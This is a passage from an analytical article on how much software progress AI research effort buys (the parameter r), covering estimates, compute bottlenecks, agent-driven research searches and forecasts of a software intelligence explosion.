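| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The values of r are ln 2/ln 3 (about 0.63) and ln 2/ln 1.5 (about 1.71). Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but when r is above 1 the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. Taken literally, the example gives infinitely many doublings within eight months, but in practice r has to fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

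### How well anyone knows r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The interval for chess is calculated from their standard error.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
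| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the chess estimate uses detailed data. Contributors to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, log every test they run, so the team had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of tests to measure effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from fitting the whole series. Many quoted values of r come from this kind of division, which is valid only once both efficiency and effort are growing steadily.

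The team had only a single average rate of progress for each of the other four fields. It measured effort by counting authors of papers on the subject, and its starting assumption allowed r to be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. One observation narrowed this range a lot, but the result depends on whether author counts measure effort well.

The team also tested the model on the productivity of the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Researcher numbers and productivity rose together so smoothly that the 67 yearly figures carried about as much information as three independent ones. From these data, the team could not rule out that research effort had no effect. Estimates for language models are likely to have the same problem, since staff, chips and efficiency have all been rising together.

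For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1. They took the rate of threefold a year that Ho's team had estimated in 2024 and divided its logarithm by that of the growth in effort, also about threefold a year for both staff and chips. They list the rate of efficiency gains inside laboratories, and the division of research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, among the biggest unknowns. The estimate therefore changes with the choice of rate:

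| Rate of progress | Yearly factor | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes in the September 2026 experiment | 1.24 | 0.2 |
| The NanoGPT speedrun | 1.61 | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.0 |
| Ho's best guess for all training (2026) | 10 | 2.1 |

The top two values underestimate r because the effort figure includes people and chips working on data and later training, while the rates cover only recipes. Even so, if most of the tenfold rate comes from better data, the returns to architecture work alone could well be below 1.

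Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found estimates of r on both sides of 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and warned that both effort and progress are poorly measured. Eth and Davidson raised the estimates from single fields to a best guess of 1 to 4, to allow for techniques added after the main training run and for new capabilities, each of which they thought might double r. They lowered this guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the number of chips stops growing.

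### What happens to r when compute stops growing

That cut reflects two different ways in which past progress may have relied on growing compute.

The first is that some savings, such as the transformer's, grow with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. In the usual one, capability is A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) · T, so with T fixed, further research on algorithms gains nothing once A reaches T.

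According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), r would be half as large if progress were half as fast with constant training compute. This matches the group's comparison of halving times, which are 7 months with growing compute and 13 months without that growth. Halving a central estimate of 1 or 1.5 puts r below the threshold or close to it.

The counter-argument is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have reason to look for methods that work well at that budget, as many academic groups do now. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction, since larger budgets could make possible improvements that nobody can foresee today.

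Researchers also need compute to run experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the operations used in the experiments each original paper reported. The transformer's experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP and those for RMS normalization took 1.4 × 10^20. Nine innovations took almost none, because they do the same arithmetic in a more efficient order and need no full training run to check. For the rest, the total per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on experiments per innovation roughly doubled annually.

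This could mean that new ideas take more compute to find, or only that researchers used the chips they had. About half of the innovations took less compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the totals leave out failed experiments and the later tests at larger scale that a developer needs to trust a saving that depends on scale. Compute for the largest training runs also grew faster, by 4 to 5 times a year, so the gap between them and the typical published experiment widened.

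In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years, and estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two can replace each other, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits progress however many researchers there are.

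They estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58 when they counted research compute in operations, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate was −0.10 when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, because each such experiment became more expensive as models grew and companies kept paying for them. The true value can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

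Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two ways of counting. Their data are also rough, since they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the results, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second one. The choice also depends on whether a small test predicts the saving at full size. If it does, operations are the right thing to count. Otherwise, large experiments are.

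### Searches by AI agents

AI agents may already be reducing the research effort needed for each saving. An agent built on a language model writes each change, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next, whereas the evolutionary searches of 2019 and 2021 altered designs at random.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The routine ran 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu cite this result as an early example of AI speeding up its own development. AlphaEvolve changed a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, and left the model's design the same, so the saving carries over to a full-sized model without a series of test runs.

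ASI-Arch, a 2025 system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searched for architectures. Its agents proposed variants of linear attention, trained them and analysed the results, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. The developers counted 106 designs that beat the best existing ones, but they compared loss and benchmark scores at small model sizes and gave no compute multiplier. Because the 106 were selected from 1,773 designs, some will have scored well by chance.

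In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. He let an agent work on nanochat for about two days. It mostly changed settings, such as the optimizer's parameters, the initialization and the amount of regularization, but it also found that the attention layer was missing a scale factor. Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with twice as many layers, where they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

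| Search | What changed | Experiments | Accepted changes | Saving | Held at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Kernel | not published | 1 | 1% of training time | Yes, in Gemini |
| ASI-Arch | Architecture | 1,773 | 106 | No multiplier | Tested only on small models |
| autoresearch | Mostly settings | about 700 | about 20 | 11% of training time | Yes, at twice the depth |

Karpathy's agent needed about 35 experiments per accepted change, and the average change saved 0.6%. Savings that small would hardly justify a human researcher's time, but they can justify running an agent overnight. However, the changes combined to a factor of only 1.12, less than the speedrun's contributors gained in a typical half-year, and a one-off round of tuning can only correct settings that were wrong to begin with.

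From interviews with contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the total human effort as about $250,000. The record time had by then fallen about 34-fold, equivalent to some 350 improvements of 1%, so the average one took about $700. The latest improvements therefore cost more than three times the average, a sign of diminishing returns. The real difference is probably larger, because contributors took many early ideas from published research that others had paid for.

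METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same speed-up. Agents do better below it and people do better above it. For models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, a budget with which people achieve a speed-up of only one or two per cent. The agents found cheap improvements quickly and then stopped progressing. Before that test, four speedrun records had been credited to an AI agent alongside a human contributor, and METR judged those contributions "relatively shallow". METR has not published results for the stronger models of late 2026, whose horizons may be much higher.

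The laboratories' own figures for 2026, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect, mostly describe research effort. Anthropic staff estimated in April that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. The model's choices about research beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these figures measures savings in training compute. If effort grows this fast and savings grow more slowly, the returns to effort are falling.

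Agents probably do better at kernels and settings than at architecture because kernels and settings are easier to check. Checking a faster kernel requires timing it and confirming that its output is the same, while checking a new architecture requires training runs at several sizes. Gains from kernels and settings also run out. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. If one part of a training step takes half the time, making that part ten times faster makes the whole step only about 1.8 times faster, and speeding up that part alone can never make the step more than twice as fast.

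### How forecasts use the rate

Eth and Davidson assumed that efficiency currently doubles every six months, or rises fourfold a year. This was a compromise between the 8 months that Ho's team had estimated for training and about 4 months from falling prices for running models. They suggested that AI systems doing the research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The pace after that depends on r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and software improves about 30-fold in a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last.

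The starting rate is far above what recipes alone have delivered, which is a 1.24- to 1.61-fold efficiency gain a year, or a doubling every 1.5 to 3.2 years. Forethought acknowledged in September 2026 that much of the measured progress may come from better data, and that data will be harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. It treats this as a one-time slowdown that makes every later step harder by about the same proportion, so if steps were getting shorter before, they still do. That argument holds only if the proportion stays constant, and there is no evidence yet from data above the human level.

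*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses more cautious assumptions. It starts with software efficiency growing 70% a year, a doubling in about 12 months, and sets r at 1.25 based on work by Erdil's team. Its β is 0.32, so if research spending stayed constant, the growth rate would halve for roughly every ninefold gain in efficiency. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also assumes in its forecasting model that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Under that assumption, progress accelerates only if AI systems become better researchers quickly enough to compensate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a penalty for parallel work but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether those shortages would stop an acceleration.

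In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho pointed out that forecasts assuming a threefold yearly gain underestimate r if the true rate is tenfold, and overestimate it if much of the gain comes from scaling up a few old ideas. He thought the overestimation mattered more and became less confident in an explosion, though he still gave about a 15% chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year.

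The result of the calculation by Cunningham's group depends heavily on this choice. The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, because then a doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey came over about 16 points, or 9% per point, which is too little. With Ho's tenfold rate, r would be 2.1 and the requirement would fall to 7%, so the same survey would indicate that progress is already accelerating by itself. Halving r to allow for constant training compute would raise the requirement back to about 15%.
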